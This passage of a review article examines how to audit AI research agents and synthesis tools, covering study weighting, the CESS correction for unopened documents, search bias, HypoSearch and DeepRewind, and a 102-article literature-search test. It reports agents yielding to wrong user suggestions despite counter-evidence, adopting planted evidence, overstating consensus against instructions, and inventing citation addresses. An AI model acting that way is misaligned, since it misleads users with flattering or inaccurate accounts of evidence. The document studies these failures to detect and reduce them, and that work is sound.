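The cause is the report's implicit weighting. "Two of three trials" counts each trial equally, although Cusco had about sixteen times as many participants as either of the others. Equal weights can be reasonable when an auditor adopts them openly, as Xiao and colleagues do for their candidate pool, but readers of this report can't tell that anyone chose them.

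Citation tracing would find nothing wrong with the report. ConflictScore would flag the claim that exercise reduces pain, but with a ratio of only 1/3, because it also counts each document once.

### Systems that state their weights

Some automated systems calculate how much weight each study gets instead of leaving it to the wording of the summary. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes a system that writes a review protocol, searches for studies, extracts their statistics and runs a random-effects meta-analysis. For a question about how persuasive language models are, it retrieved 28 records, judged 19 studies eligible after reading the full text, and pooled 20 effect estimates from 8 of them. A reader can check the weights of those 8 studies. The other 11 eligible studies have no weight, so an auditor would still need to find out why they were not pooled and whether their results went in the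 opposite direction from the pooled result.

Weights can reasonably depend on more than precision. *Eligibility-Aware Evidence Synthesis* (2026) notes that conventional meta-analysis relies mainly on precision and so assumes that the trials studied comparable populations. Its system, EligMeta, gives more weight to trials whose entry criteria match the patients in question. A language model helps write the selection rules and read the criteria, while ordinary software selects the trials and calculates the weights. If the Cusco trial had enrolled only people with mild pain, this approach could reduce its influence on a conclusion about severe pain, and the reader would see by how much.

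### What influences a model's weighting

Without an explicit calculation, superficial features of the input can affect how much a piece of evidence counts. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small open models 160 words of evidence for one answer to a contested question. The words and their order stayed the same, but they were presented either as one record or as four records of 40 words. The researchers then measured how strongly each model preferred that answer.

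Splitting text from one document into four records raised the model's preference by 10 to 33 percentage points, while merging text from four different sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. In seven of eight comparisons, splitting the text had a larger effect than lengthening a single record from 40 words to 160. The direction of the effect stayed the same when Liu, Zhou and Wang kept the number of slots and the length of the input constant.

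The experiment used short passages and a choice between two answers, so the size of the effect in a full research report is unknown. But research agents often retrieve the same trial as a preprint, a journal article and a press release, so a system with this weakness could count the Accra trial three times and the Cusco trial once.

DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, tested more directly whether summaries follow the balance of evidence. They took 139 Cochrane reviews with conflicting trials and removed enough trials from each to change the meta-analysis result from a significant effect to no significant effect, or vice versa. Models up to GPT-4 then summarised the remaining trials, and a classifier labelled whether each summary reported a significant effect.

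GPT-4's summaries agreed with the new meta-analysis in 53.0% of cases, compared with 64.0% for complete sets of trials from a broader group of reviews. The classifier used to measure agreement is weak, since it matched the meta-analysis for only 68.6% of summaries written by human reviewers. DeYoung and colleagues found the same weak response to changed inputs with film reviews, where they could measure the balance of opinion more finely. The mix of positive and negative reviews had to change a lot before the tone of the models' summaries changed much.

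These models are now several generations old, but a later test gives some reason to think the problem lasted at least into 2025. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave 24 models the studies that Cochrane reviewers had used and asked them 284 questions about the reviewers' conclusions. DeepSeek V3, the strongest model, answered 62.4% correctly.

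The models did better when more of the individual studies agreed with the reviewers' overall answer. The exercise trials lack that agreement, since two of the three point away from the inverse-variance result. Polzak and colleagues also found that all the models showed too little scepticism towards low-quality findings. The models were given the studies, so a failure to find them cannot explain the wrong answers. However, they sometimes received only a study's abstract and so had less information than the reviewers.

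### Removing a study and writing the report again

A leave-one-out test can show how much a particular study contributes to a conclusion. The auditor removes the study from the input, has the system write the report again, and compares the two conclusions. Meta-analysts do the same with their calculations to see whether a single study determines the result. For the exercise programme, the calculations give these averages:

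| Trials included | Plain average | Inverse-variance average | Random-effects average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.26 | 0.001 | 0.22 |
| Without Accra | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.15 |
| Without Bergen | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.13 |
| Without Cusco | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

If a system weights trials by precision, removing Cusco, the largest trial, should change its conclusion from "no effect" to "reduces pain", and removing either small trial should change almost nothing. If the system reports a clear benefit both with and without Cusco, that trial had no visible influence on the conclusion, even though the original report cited it.

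The auditor should keep the other documents fixed, because an agent that can search again may find Cusco again or compensate with studies that were not in the first report. The auditor must also remove any review or news article that describes the removed trial. Removing a long paper also shortens the input and moves the remaining papers closer together, so the auditor needs a control that removes an irrelevant document of similar length instead, like the unrelated deletions in COVERAGE-TRACE.

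The order of the documents may matter too. DeYoung and colleagues shuffled the trials in each review up to 100 times and found that the order alone could reverse a summary's conclusion, although GPT-4 was less sensitive than most of the other models. *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization* (2022) reports a significant effect of shuffling on only one dataset. The two results are compatible because the second concerns average performance, which can stay the same while individual conclusions flip in both directions.

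Leave-one-out tests are also harder to interpret because a system can write two different reports from the same input. COVERAGE-TRACE avoids this problem by scoring a fixed text. *Not too long do read* (2025) found "significant instability" in AI-written summaries of scientific papers, including extreme variation in their length. Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant change in the overall rate of generalised conclusions when they repeated their tests, but individual summaries could still have changed.

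Suppose a system concludes in 60% of runs with all three trials that the exercise programme works, and in 90% of runs without Cusco. If the auditor runs each version once, they will see the expected change only 36% of the time (0.4 × 0.9) and no change 58% of the time. Two runs that both include all three trials would disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), so a single difference is weak evidence that removing Cusco changed the conclusion.

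The auditor would need about 32 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 60% and 90% at the usual significance level. Testing all three exercise trials this way takes 128 runs, including those with the complete input. A report that cites 30 studies would need 992. Setting the temperature to 0 may reduce the variation, but the auditor would then be testing a setting that most users never encounter.

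The test can also miss the importance of studies with the same finding. If two large trials both found no benefit, removing either one leaves the other to support that conclusion, so both appear unimportant. The auditor would have to remove them together, as DeYoung and colleagues did with groups of trials. Testing every combination is impractical, so it makes sense to start with the studies that carry the most weight in an explicit meta-analysis.

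## Estimating what the unread documents show with CESS

A leave-one-out test can only remove studies that reached the system's input. An agent may come across other studies that it never opens, and some of them could have changed its conclusion. In September 2026, Xiao and colleagues proposed Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS) to account for these unopened studies. CESS estimates which way the evidence in the whole candidate pool points, using the few documents the agent opened and a log of how likely it was to open each one.

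### How early findings steer a search

An agent's first findings can affect what it searches for next, which results it opens and when it stops. Xiao and Yu (2026) tested this in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, using ten models and 1,000 small collections of documents. They invented the people and events in the documents, so the models could not answer from memory.

In one experiment, the user named a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. The table compares these runs with runs on the same questions without a suggestion. The middle three columns show changes in percentage points. The last column shows how often the agent still gave a wrong answer that named the suggestion, among runs in which it opened a document contradicting that suggestion.

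| Model | Correct answers | Runs that retrieved counter-evidence | Runs that opened it | Still wrong after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | −55.5 | −55.0 | 12% |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | −9.5 | −32.5 | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 | −0.5 | −7.0 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +2.0 | +2.0 | +0.5 | 0% |

Luna retrieved much less counter-evidence, possibly because it repeated the suggested name in its queries and the keyword search then returned documents containing that name. Qwen3-Next still retrieved most of the counter-evidence but often didn't open it. MiniMax usually opened the counter-evidence it retrieved but still often gave the wrong answer. The suggestion had no detectable effect on Opus 5 or two other Claude models.

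The order of the results also mattered. In another experiment, the search tool returned the same three documents in one of two orders. Putting the document supporting the wrong answer before the one supporting the correct answer raised the share of wrong answers by 7.6 to 66 percentage points in nine of the ten models. When the researchers instead supplied all the relevant documents in full, only one model showed a detectable order effect.

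A decisive document can have no influence even when it ranks first in the search results. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) placed a page containing the answer at the top of agents' first search results, but the agents often didn't open it. Putting the decisive passage directly into the input worked much better, raising accuracy by 51.0 percentage points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron compared with a neutral passage, on about 25 questions each. In a separate test, returning 20 results per search instead of five raised the recall of pages containing the answer by 8.6 points but changed accuracy by only 0.5 (95% confidence interval −5.0 to 6.0).

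The chance of stopping early limits how much a larger search budget can help. *DRNOISE* models research as a search that may end after any step. Suppose an agent needs two pieces of evidence to refute a false claim. Before each search it has a 20% chance of stopping, and each search has a 50% chance of finding the next piece. At each step, the agent therefore has a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance of continuing and finding the next piece. Its chance of finding a piece before stopping is 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.4), or two thirds, and its chance of finding both is about 44%, even with an unlimited budget.

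The documents an agent reads are therefore not a random sample of those available, and reading more documents chosen in the same way may not correct the bias.

### Correcting the average

Xiao and colleagues give each document an evidence score between −1 and 1. The sign indicates which side of a claim the document supports, and the size indicates how strongly. They then define two averages:

pool target = sum of the scores of all documents in the pool / number of documents in the pool

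opened average = sum of the scores of the documents opened / number of documents opened

The pool target is the quantity an auditor wants to know. The opened average is easy to calculate but can be badly biased.

Systematic reviewers already use a statistical method for the related problem of deciding when they have screened enough papers. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (Stevenson and Bin-Hezam, 2023) describes tools that estimate how many relevant papers remain unread. One of them, AutoStop, samples highly ranked papers more often. It corrects for this with the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which weights each paper by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a relevant paper with a one in ten chance of selection counts as ten relevant papers.

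CESS applies the same weighting to errors in a prediction:

1. Before the search, a statistical model predicts the score of every document in the pool.
2. During the search, the software logs the probability of each choice and of continuing to each round.
3. For every document opened, CESS subtracts the predicted score from the actual one and divides the difference by the logged probabilities.
4. It adds the average of these corrections to the average prediction for the pool.

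As a formula:

raw estimate = average prediction + (1/K) × sum over rounds of [(score − prediction) / (N × p × s)]

Here N is the number of documents in the pool and K is the maximum number of rounds. For each round, p is the probability of choosing the document the agent opened, and s is the probability that the search reached that round.

### A pool of four documents

Suppose a pool contains two documents that support a claim and two that oppose it. Their scores are +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the pool target is 0. The statistical model gets the directions right but underestimates the strength, predicting +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The average prediction is also 0.

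The agent makes two draws and may draw the same document twice. Because the search tool ranks supporting documents higher, each one has a 0.4 probability of being picked on each draw, and each opposing document has a 0.1 probability. The agent never stops early, so s is 1.

In one run, the agent opens the two supporters. The opened average is 1.0, which suggests unanimous support. For each supporter the prediction was too low by 0.5, so each correction is 0.5 / (4 × 0.4) = 0.3125. The raw estimate is therefore:

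0 + (0.3125 + 0.3125) / 2 ≈ 0.31

This is still too high, but much closer to the truth. The next table shows every possible result. The last column shows the midpoint between the raw estimate and the average prediction.

| Documents opened | Chance | Opened average | Raw estimate | Half-shrunk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters only | 64% | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| One supporter, one opponent | 32% | 0.00 | −0.47 | −0.23 |
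| Opponents only | 4% | −1.00 | −1.25 | −0.63 |
| Average over all runs | | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Over many runs, the opened average settles at 0.60 and the raw estimate at the true value of 0. But the raw estimate can be far off in a single run. When the agent opens one document from each side, the opened average happens to be exactly right, while the raw estimate is −0.47. The agent is unlikely to open the opposing document, so the raw estimate gives it a large weight to offset the runs in which the agent misses both opposing documents. When the agent opens both, the raw estimate falls outside the possible range.

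Shrinkage reduces these swings by moving the raw estimate toward the average prediction:

CESS estimate = average prediction + λ × (raw estimate − average prediction)

The result is then cut off at −1 and 1. The coefficient λ lies between 0 and 1, and the example uses 0.5. In the main medical test, Xiao and colleagues used 0.55 for one model and 0.56 for the other, values they chose using separate questions. In the example, shrinkage lowers the average distance from the truth from 0.40 to 0.20, compared with 0.68 for the opened average. But the prediction alone would have given exactly 0 every time, so this auditor's estimates would have been most accurate if they had ignored what the agent read.

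An auditor can't count on such a convenient prediction. If the model had predicted +0.5 for all four documents, the raw estimate would still average 0 over many runs, but a run with two supporters would give 0.81 and a run with two opponents −3.25. The raw estimate is unbiased even when the prediction is poor, but individual estimates become much less reliable.

The probability s corrects for early stopping. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of stopping after the first document. If it continues and opens a second supporter, that document's correction doubles from 0.3125 to 0.625, and the raw estimate is 0.47. If it stops after a first supporter, the raw estimate is 0.16, because the formula still divides by two rounds. The average of the two is 0.31, which equals the estimate from a search that always continues.

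Xiao and colleagues prove that the raw estimate is unbiased under these conditions:

- The software makes all its predictions before the search that it audits.
- The logged probabilities are the ones that the system actually used.
- Every document has some chance of selection at every step, and every round has some chance of taking place.

The proof applies to the raw estimate. Shrinkage weakens this guarantee somewhat but makes the results steadier, and cutting off values outside the range can do the same.

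### When some documents are out of reach

If a document has no chance of selection, no weight can make up for its absence. The auditor can still calculate how much the unreachable documents could change the average. Let r be their share of the pool. The lowest possible pool target assumes that they all score −1, and the highest that they all score 1:

lower limit = (1 − r) × average of reachable documents − r

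upper limit = (1 − r) × average of reachable documents + r

Suppose the agent cannot reach 20% of the pool, and the reachable documents average 0.15. They contribute 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12, so the pool target lies between 0.12 − 0.20 = −0.08 and 0.12 + 0.20 = 0.32. The auditor can't tell which side the full pool supports unless the reachable documents average above 0.25 or below −0.25. If the auditor has only an estimate of that average, its uncertainty widens the interval.

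The interval can easily become too wide to be useful. In one simulation, the search chose documents by a fixed rule, which left only 3.6% of them reachable on average. The interval contained all 16,000 pool targets, but with 96.4% of the documents out of reach, it would cover about 96% of the range from −1 to 1. In real searches, the auditor also needs to know that the missing documents exist, but papers behind paywalls may never appear in the pool.

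### Results on medical reviews and a public agent

Xiao and colleagues ran their main test on 200 questions from MS2, a collection of medical systematic reviews, with 3,169 candidate studies. Two small models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, each did four rounds of searching. The researchers ran each search with the studies in three different orders: the original order, supporting studies first, and opposing studies first. They call the change in an estimate between the supporting-first and opposing-first orders its ranking sensitivity.

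They scored each study as the probability that it reports a significant increase in an outcome minus the probability that it reports a significant decrease. A trial that finds no difference scores about 0. In the nasal spray example, the six trials that found fewer attacks would score −1 and the other four about 0, so the pool target would be −0.6, while the five cited trials would average −1. On this scale, the four contrary trials move the average toward 0 but don't count against the spray.

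The second test used Open Deep Research, a public agent, on 36 debate topics from the PERSPECTRUM dataset. With two document orders and three repeats, this produced 216 searches. The main analysis uses only the first two documents the agent selected in each search. In both tests, error is the average distance between an estimate and the pool target.

| Method | MS2 error | MS2 ranking sensitivity | Public agent error | Public agent ranking sensitivity |
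|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened average | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.573 | 0.585 |
| Prediction alone | 0.257 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Unshrunk correction | 0.189 | 0.263 | 0.305 | 0.149 |
| CESS | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.229 | 0.075 |

Compared with the opened average, CESS reduced error by 9.2% on MS2 and 60.1% with the public agent. It also reduced ranking sensitivity by 39.4% on MS2 and 87.2% with the public agent. These improvements are clear, but the other rows make it unclear how much of them came from the probability correction.

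On MS2, the unshrunk correction did worse than the plain average of the opened documents on both measures. It improved on that average only after it was shrunk toward the prediction, which does not depend on document order. Shrinking any estimate toward a constant makes it less sensitive to order, so the 39.4% reduction is weak evidence that the correction itself makes conclusions more stable. Four draws may be too few for unbiasedness to help much.

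With the public agent, the prediction alone reduced the error by 58.0%, compared with 60.1% for CESS, even though it used nothing that the agent read. The correction did improve stability, lowering ranking sensitivity from 0.585 to 0.149 before any shrinkage. The further fall to 0.075 follows directly from setting λ to 0.5, which halves the sensitivity.

Xiao and colleagues anticipated the objection about shrinkage and compared CESS with a simpler shrinkage method across 28 settings. Where both methods had the same error, CESS had lower ranking sensitivity in 10 settings and higher in none. But where both had the same ranking sensitivity, CESS had lower error in only 3 settings and higher error in 10. The remaining settings showed no detectable difference.

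In a longer test on the 36 debate topics, with up to ten rounds allowed, CESS had an error of 0.310, compared with 0.411 for the opened average. Using the average target from earlier, unrelated questions as the estimate gave a lower error than either, at 0.279. Moving the opened average three quarters of the way toward that average target reduced the error to 0.243. CESS also misjudged whether a pool was positive, negative or neutral in 52.1% of cases, compared with 41.9% for the opened average. The opened average would therefore have been the better choice for an auditor who mainly wants to know which side the evidence favours.

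In the same test, the selection probabilities made the estimate less dependent on document order but no more accurate. When the researchers replaced them with equal probabilities, ranking sensitivity rose from 0.161 to 0.435, while the error hardly changed (0.307 instead of 0.310).

### Measuring what the search changed

Xiao and colleagues prove that an auditor cannot measure how much a biased ranking affects an agent by calculating a CESS estimate under each ranking and comparing the two.

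In the pool of four documents, a ranking that favours supporters gives an opened average of 0.60 over many runs, and one that favours opponents to the same degree gives −0.60. Changing the ranking therefore has a large effect on what the agent reads, shifting the opened average by 1.20. The raw estimate averages 0 under both rankings, so the difference between the two corrected results is also 0.

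If a method gives the same expected answer under every search policy, the expected difference between its answers under any two policies is zero. Two matching CESS estimates therefore don't prove that the ranking had no influence, although someone could easily think they do.

To measure the influence, the researchers have to change the search and observe what the agent reads. They did this on the 200 MS2 questions by varying two decisions. Either the agent chose the documents or the software drew them at random with equal probability, and separately, either the agent decided when to stop or the search always ran for ten rounds. Each of two models ran every combination three times per question, for a total of 200 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 4,800 searches.

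The effect of letting the agent choose documents was fairly repeatable, scoring 0.68 for OLMo and 0.69 for Qwen on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between repeats. The effect of letting the agent decide when to stop scored only about 0.10 for both. Agents that controlled their own stopping finished after about five rounds on average, but the effect on the evidence for any one question varied so much that three repeats were too few to measure it reliably.

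As the theorem implies, differences between CESS estimates correlated only weakly with the measured effects of selection, with rank correlations of 0.27 and 0.24. When the researchers also kept the queries the same, the correlations fell to −0.03 and 0.09. An auditor who wants to know whether a search engine's ranking biases what an agent reads should therefore compare the uncorrected opened averages from repeated runs.

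### What an audit with CESS requires

The logged probabilities are the hardest requirement to meet. An ordinary agent picks a document by writing its name or address, and nobody records how likely it was to pick a different one. In the public-agent test, the researchers replaced the search tool with their own software, which gave every document at least about a 1% chance of being picked and recorded all the probabilities. In the ten-round test, the model only recommended whether to stop. The software then had a 75% or 10% chance of stopping, depending on the recommendation.

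Most search tools return a short list, so documents outside it have no chance of being selected at that step. An auditor of such a system would have to use the interval or change the system. Estimated selection probabilities might substitute for exact ones. In a simulation, both gave about the same error (0.057 for the estimates), but the researchers based their estimates on ranking features they could see, and a commercial search engine may not disclose its own.

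The method also needs a fixed pool, and a trial missing from it, such as Oslo, cannot affect the estimate. Once an auditor has assembled the pool, it is simpler to score every document and calculate the target directly. With about 16 studies per question in MS2, this would not take long. CESS makes more sense when a pool holds hundreds of long papers, or when an operator wants to check thousands of searches without scoring every document.

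Equal weights can make even a perfect estimate misleading. If a positive score favours exercise, the three back-pain trials would score about 1, 1 and 0. This gives a pool target of 0.67, although inverse-variance weighting put the effect at practically zero. An auditor would need to give the large Cusco trial more weight before the search to avoid confirming the report's mistake.

CESS also examines only what the agent opened. The agent opened the Pune trial and then left it out of the report, but CESS counts it as evidence read. An auditor has to compare the estimate with the report's conclusion to notice such an omission, and even then the estimate doesn't identify the missing study.

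### Preventing early commitment

Developers can also try to stop an agent from settling on one side too early, most simply by telling it to look for evidence against its leading answer. Xiao and Yu tried this with agents that had received a wrong suggestion, and the results varied widely. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30.1 percentage points, although it opened counter-evidence hardly more often than before. MiniMax opened counter-evidence 7.0 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

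HypoSearch makes the agent explore several directions before choosing one. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Explore Before Committing* after sorting failed searches by the earliest error the agent could not recover from. About 78% of failures on BrowseComp began while the agent was still looking for a direction, compared with about 6% on GAIA, another test for AI assistants.

HypoSearch first checks whether a question has one obvious next step. If it doesn't, a model proposes up to five hypotheses, and a separate search starts from each one with a limited budget. Each search reports the evidence for and against its hypothesis, and anything unresolved. Another model then compares the evidence and either answers or suggests a new round of searches. That model is instructed not to decide mainly by majority vote, since several searches may repeat the same error.

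On BC-small, a reduced version of BrowseComp, HypoSearch raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-122B from 46.7% to 60.0%. Running five independent searches and keeping the most confident answer gave 58.3%. All scores on this benchmark are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests it has 60 questions. If so, HypoSearch beat the best alternative by one question with each of the three models tested. However, it used fewer tool calls. With Kimi-K25, it made 132.5 per question, compared with about 205 for five independent searches.

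The gains were smaller on ResearchRubrics, where HypoSearch scored between 0.9 and 4.9 points higher than a single search. ResearchRubrics scores long research answers, so it comes closest to research synthesis. The method may also miss counter-evidence if all the hypotheses support the same view. Its instructions call for varied starting points but don't require one that contradicts the leading view. For the nasal spray, the five branches could all cover why it works, for whom and at what dose.

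DeepRewind leaves the agent with a single search but checks each intermediate conclusion before accepting it. Its developers call the problem premature commitment. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) uses this term for early settling that prevents useful revision, and points out that such a run can look perfectly coherent. Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPREWIND*, added their checks to Open Deep Research. The software records which sources, claims, plans and draft passages depend on each other, and a language model predicts what would follow from accepting a conclusion. The software then calculates a risk:

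risk = [(narrowing + information loss + recovery cost) / 3] × (1 − chance of detecting a contradiction later)

All the quantities lie between 0 and 1. Narrowing measures how far the conclusion would rule out competing hypotheses, and recovery cost measures how much work it would take to undo the conclusion. Information loss is the share of the evidence found so far that contradicts the conclusion, weighted by reliability. DeepRewind accepts the conclusion if the risk is 0.35 or lower, unless the evidence is closely contested. If strong contradicting evidence turns up later, DeepRewind withdraws the conclusion and marks the plans and passages that relied on it as out of date.

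Across four models and two benchmarks, DeepRewind raised the recall of expected findings by an average of 3.6 percentage points and precision by 3.1. With GPT-4o, the share of accepted conclusions that later evidence contradicted fell from 31.7% to 13.1%. Most of that reduction came from blocking conclusions before they were accepted, since checking without the ability to withdraw accepted conclusions lowered the share to 14.5%. The extra steps made runs 14% slower. Recall remained low, reaching at most 40.3%, with GPT-5.4.

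Abaskohi and colleagues also planted evidence at the start of the search. When this evidence contradicted the proposition being investigated, GPT-4o avoided adopting the planted position without independent support in only 38.2% of runs. With DeepRewind, the figure was 76.0%.

DeepRewind is less suited to cases in which the agent has found no counter-evidence. If everything the agent has read agrees, information loss is 0 and the average of the three terms can't exceed 0.67. When the model gives no estimate for the chance of detecting a contradiction later, the software assumes 0.5. The risk is then at most 0.33, and DeepRewind accepts the conclusion. Abaskohi and colleagues found such cases among their failed runs, in which reliable but incomplete evidence made a conclusion seem safe. Their measure of premature commitment has the same weakness, because it counts only conclusions that the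 agent later finds evidence against, so an agent that read five favourable trials and stopped would get a perfect score.

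## A 102-article test of what AI tools fail to find

CESS cannot account for a trial that is missing from the candidate pool. An auditor usually needs a reference corpus to find such a trial. The auditor gives an AI system a question that human reviewers have already researched and calculates what share of the reviewers' studies the system finds.

Librarians test search strategies in the same way. *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* describes a test of three search strategies against the 2,014 trials in 105 Cochrane reviews. The best strategy retrieved 1,422 of the 1,456 trials indexed in Medline, a medical database. Its relative recall, meaning recall measured against what other people have found, was 98%. Measured against all 2,014 trials, including the 558 that were not in Medline, it would be 71%.

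The reviewers may also have missed studies. *Automated citation searching in systematic review production* notes that this can make the original search look better than it was and a new tool look worse, because the tool gets no credit for finding a relevant study the reviewers overlooked.

### Five searches for one phrase

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, by Abdullah Al Kalbani, David Schultz and colleagues, uses a 2025 review of the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. Schultz, who led the review, and his coauthors searched four sources for the exact phrase "Spanish plume" and found 102 peer-reviewed articles published between 1968 and 2023. They classified 18 as substantial and 84 as mentioning the plume only in passing.

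An article qualifies if it contains the phrase. This rule leaves little room to argue about which articles the tools should have found. Most audits of medical questions lack such a clear rule.

The test follows four stages of writing a review: finding the articles, interpreting each one, synthesising them and proposing future research. The researchers tested five tools on the first stage in July and August 2026. They disqualified a sixth, NotebookLM, because its search used the public dataset behind the review. Two of the five, Codex and Claude Code, are coding agents that run on the user's computer and can use its browser, so the researchers could also test them with a university library login.

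| Tool | Articles found in the first search | Articles found with library login |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 40 | not tested |
| Gemini Deep Research | 16 | not tested |
| Claude Code | 15 | 79 |
| Claude (web interface) | 7 | not tested |

The five tools together found 57 articles in the first search and missed 45. Gemini reported 35 articles but named only 16, so some of the other 19 may be among the 45. Each tool found between 4 and 12 of the 18 substantial articles.

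Each tool ran once, and the five did not all have the same login and browser settings, so the table is weak evidence about which tool searches best. The comparison with and without a library login is more informative because each agent received the same prompt both times.

### What the library login changed

Most of the gain came from journals on the publisher Wiley's platform. Codex found 21 of the 62 articles there before the login and 53 after it, while Claude Code found 12 before and 53 after.

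Subscriptions were one barrier, and blocks on automated requests were another. Articles in the American Meteorological Society's journals are free to read a year after publication, but the society's website blocked Claude Code's requests, and before the login the agent found none of the 11 in the corpus. Codex was not blocked and found 8. Logging in gave the agents subscription access and also got them past some of these blocks, so the test can't separate the two effects.

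Wiley provides older articles in the journal *Weather* only as scanned images, so a search for "Spanish plume" can't match the phrase in their text. Some databases don't search full text. Web of Science, which searches only titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11 results for the phrase, compared with 183 from Google Scholar.

The login also changed which articles were missing. Without it, Codex's recall was only 28% for pre-2000 articles, compared with 59% for articles that appeared in 2020 or later. With it, the two figures rose to 72% and 74%, which nearly closed the gap between older and recent articles. Claude Code improved from 6% to 39% for the older articles and from 33% to 93% for the recent ones, so a large gap remained.

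### Low recall without selective omission

In *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, Leon and Kudelka (2026) report low overlap between AI searches and a librarian's baseline compiled from Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar. They compared four tools in 16 runs, keeping at most 20 records per run. Their final set contained 37 studies. Prompts in ordinary language often produced too few records, and many records had faulty identifiers or other errors. The results improved when the tools wrote Boolean queries (search terms joined by words such as AND and OR) and the researchers ran these in Scopus. More of the records could then be checked, but repeated runs still gave different results.

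The limit of 20 records restricts what we can learn from the overlap. Measured against Leon and Kudelka's 37 studies, even a perfect run could find only 20, or 54%.

Low recall alone does not show selective omission, because a tool may miss supporting and contrary studies equally often. Al Kalbani and colleagues found that miss rates varied by publisher and year, but they did not test whether the rates varied by the articles' results. Their corpus was defined by a phrase, so there is no single claim that its articles support or contradict.

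A lean by year can still produce a lean by result. Across all five tools, the first search found 48% of the articles from 1995 to 2019 and 78% of those from 2020 onward. Suppose a tool had the same rates for a medical question on which the older studies are mostly contrary:

| Period | Supporting studies | Contrary studies | Supporting studies found | Contrary studies found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
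| 1995–2019 | 20 | 30 | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| 2020 onward | 40 | 10 | 31.2 | 7.8 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 40.8 (68%) | 22.2 (56%) |

The tool misses a larger share of the contrary studies even though it did not use their results. This gap of 12 percentage points is much smaller than the 30-point gap between the periods because each period contains both supporting and contrary studies. An auditor could check whether date explains the 12-point gap by comparing recall for the two kinds of study within each period, and here it is the same for both.

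### Given all 102 articles

For the remaining stages, the researchers gave Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM the PDFs of all 102 articles, so lack of access could no longer explain an omission.

In the second stage, each tool filled in a database with one row per article. All three classified the 18 substantial articles correctly, but Codex also classified 79% of passing mentions as substantial, NotebookLM 77% and Claude Code 40%. Their quotations were much more reliable than their classifications. Every quotation from Codex and Claude Code appeared word for word in the cited article, as did 94 of NotebookLM's 101.

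Mistaking a mention of a subject for a discussion of it makes the literature on that subject look more substantial than it is. The equivalent in a medical synthesis would be counting an article as a study of the nasal spray because its introduction mentions the spray.

In the third stage, the tools wrote syntheses on ten themes. Two experts, one of them Schultz, rated the syntheses without knowing which tool had written each one. They found them largely accurate but not very insightful, and gave every tool a higher average for accuracy than for insight. Both also noticed that the tools overstated how much the articles agree. NotebookLM described an "absolute consensus", although the tools had been instructed not to call anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it.

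One synthesis called the plume moist, repeating a mistake found in some of the 102 articles. The 1968 article that first explained the mechanism, which all three tools cited, defines the plume as dry air lying over moister air. Citation tracing could miss this mistake because a real source supports it.

Codex left out 5 of the 14 articles that the review calls "informative", which make up most of the substantial group. It cited seven of the eight published before 2020 but only two of the six published later, although its first search had found recent articles more often than old ones. Chance could explain a difference this small in a single run, but it illustrates that a tool can favor older articles when choosing what to cite even if its search favored recent ones.

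Claude Code cited all 18 substantial articles, but it cited 79 of the 102 articles overall, so this result doesn't show that it can distinguish the substantial ones from the rest. The same is true of a system that reports every contrary study regardless of quality.

The fourth stage used the tenth theme, which asked for gaps in the research. Codex and Claude Code proposed several topics close to those the human reviewers had recommended, such as tracing where the air comes from. NotebookLM only repeated gaps already named in the articles. All three strayed into subjects broader than the Spanish plume.

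### The claim ledger

The prompt required each synthesis to end with a claim ledger, a table that lists the main claims together with the evidence on both sides. For the nasal spray, two entries might look like this:

| Claim | Supporting sources | Contradicting or qualifying sources | Strength of evidence | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The spray reduces the number of attacks | Quito, Osaka, Cairo | Pune | Moderate | Why the trials disagree |
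| Serious side effects are rare | Quito, Osaka, Cairo, Pune | None found | Moderate | Effects after the first year |

The ledger's third column makes an omission easier to see than it would be in ordinary prose, where nothing marks a missing contrary trial. The tool has to name a contrary trial or state that it found none, and an auditor can test that statement with a search.

Unlike an evidence map, the ledger contains only the tool's own claims and the sources it identified as contradicting them. "None found" may mean that no contrary study exists, or that the tool failed to find one or misread it. The experts rated the ten themes, not the ledgers, so their scores don't show how complete the third column was. The requirement also did not stop the tools from exaggerating agreement in the text.

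### When a source cannot be opened

The auditor may face the same barriers as the tool. A citation can lead to a paywall, an abstract without the full text or a page that no longer exists.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 5% to 18% of cited web addresses did not open and 3% to 13% were invented. Some models invented every address that failed, while others cited pages that had once existed, which suggests that they had retrieved something. These rates are much higher than the 0.7% of missing records that Jeong found, perhaps because his agents cited database records, which have stable identifiers.

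| What the auditor finds | What the auditor can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A paywalled study with a public abstract | The study exists, and the abstract may give its main result | Whether the full text contains other results or serious weaknesses |
| A paywalled study with only a title | The study exists | Which way its result points |
| A dead link with an archived copy | The page existed, and the copy may support the claim | Whether the page had changed by the time the system read it |
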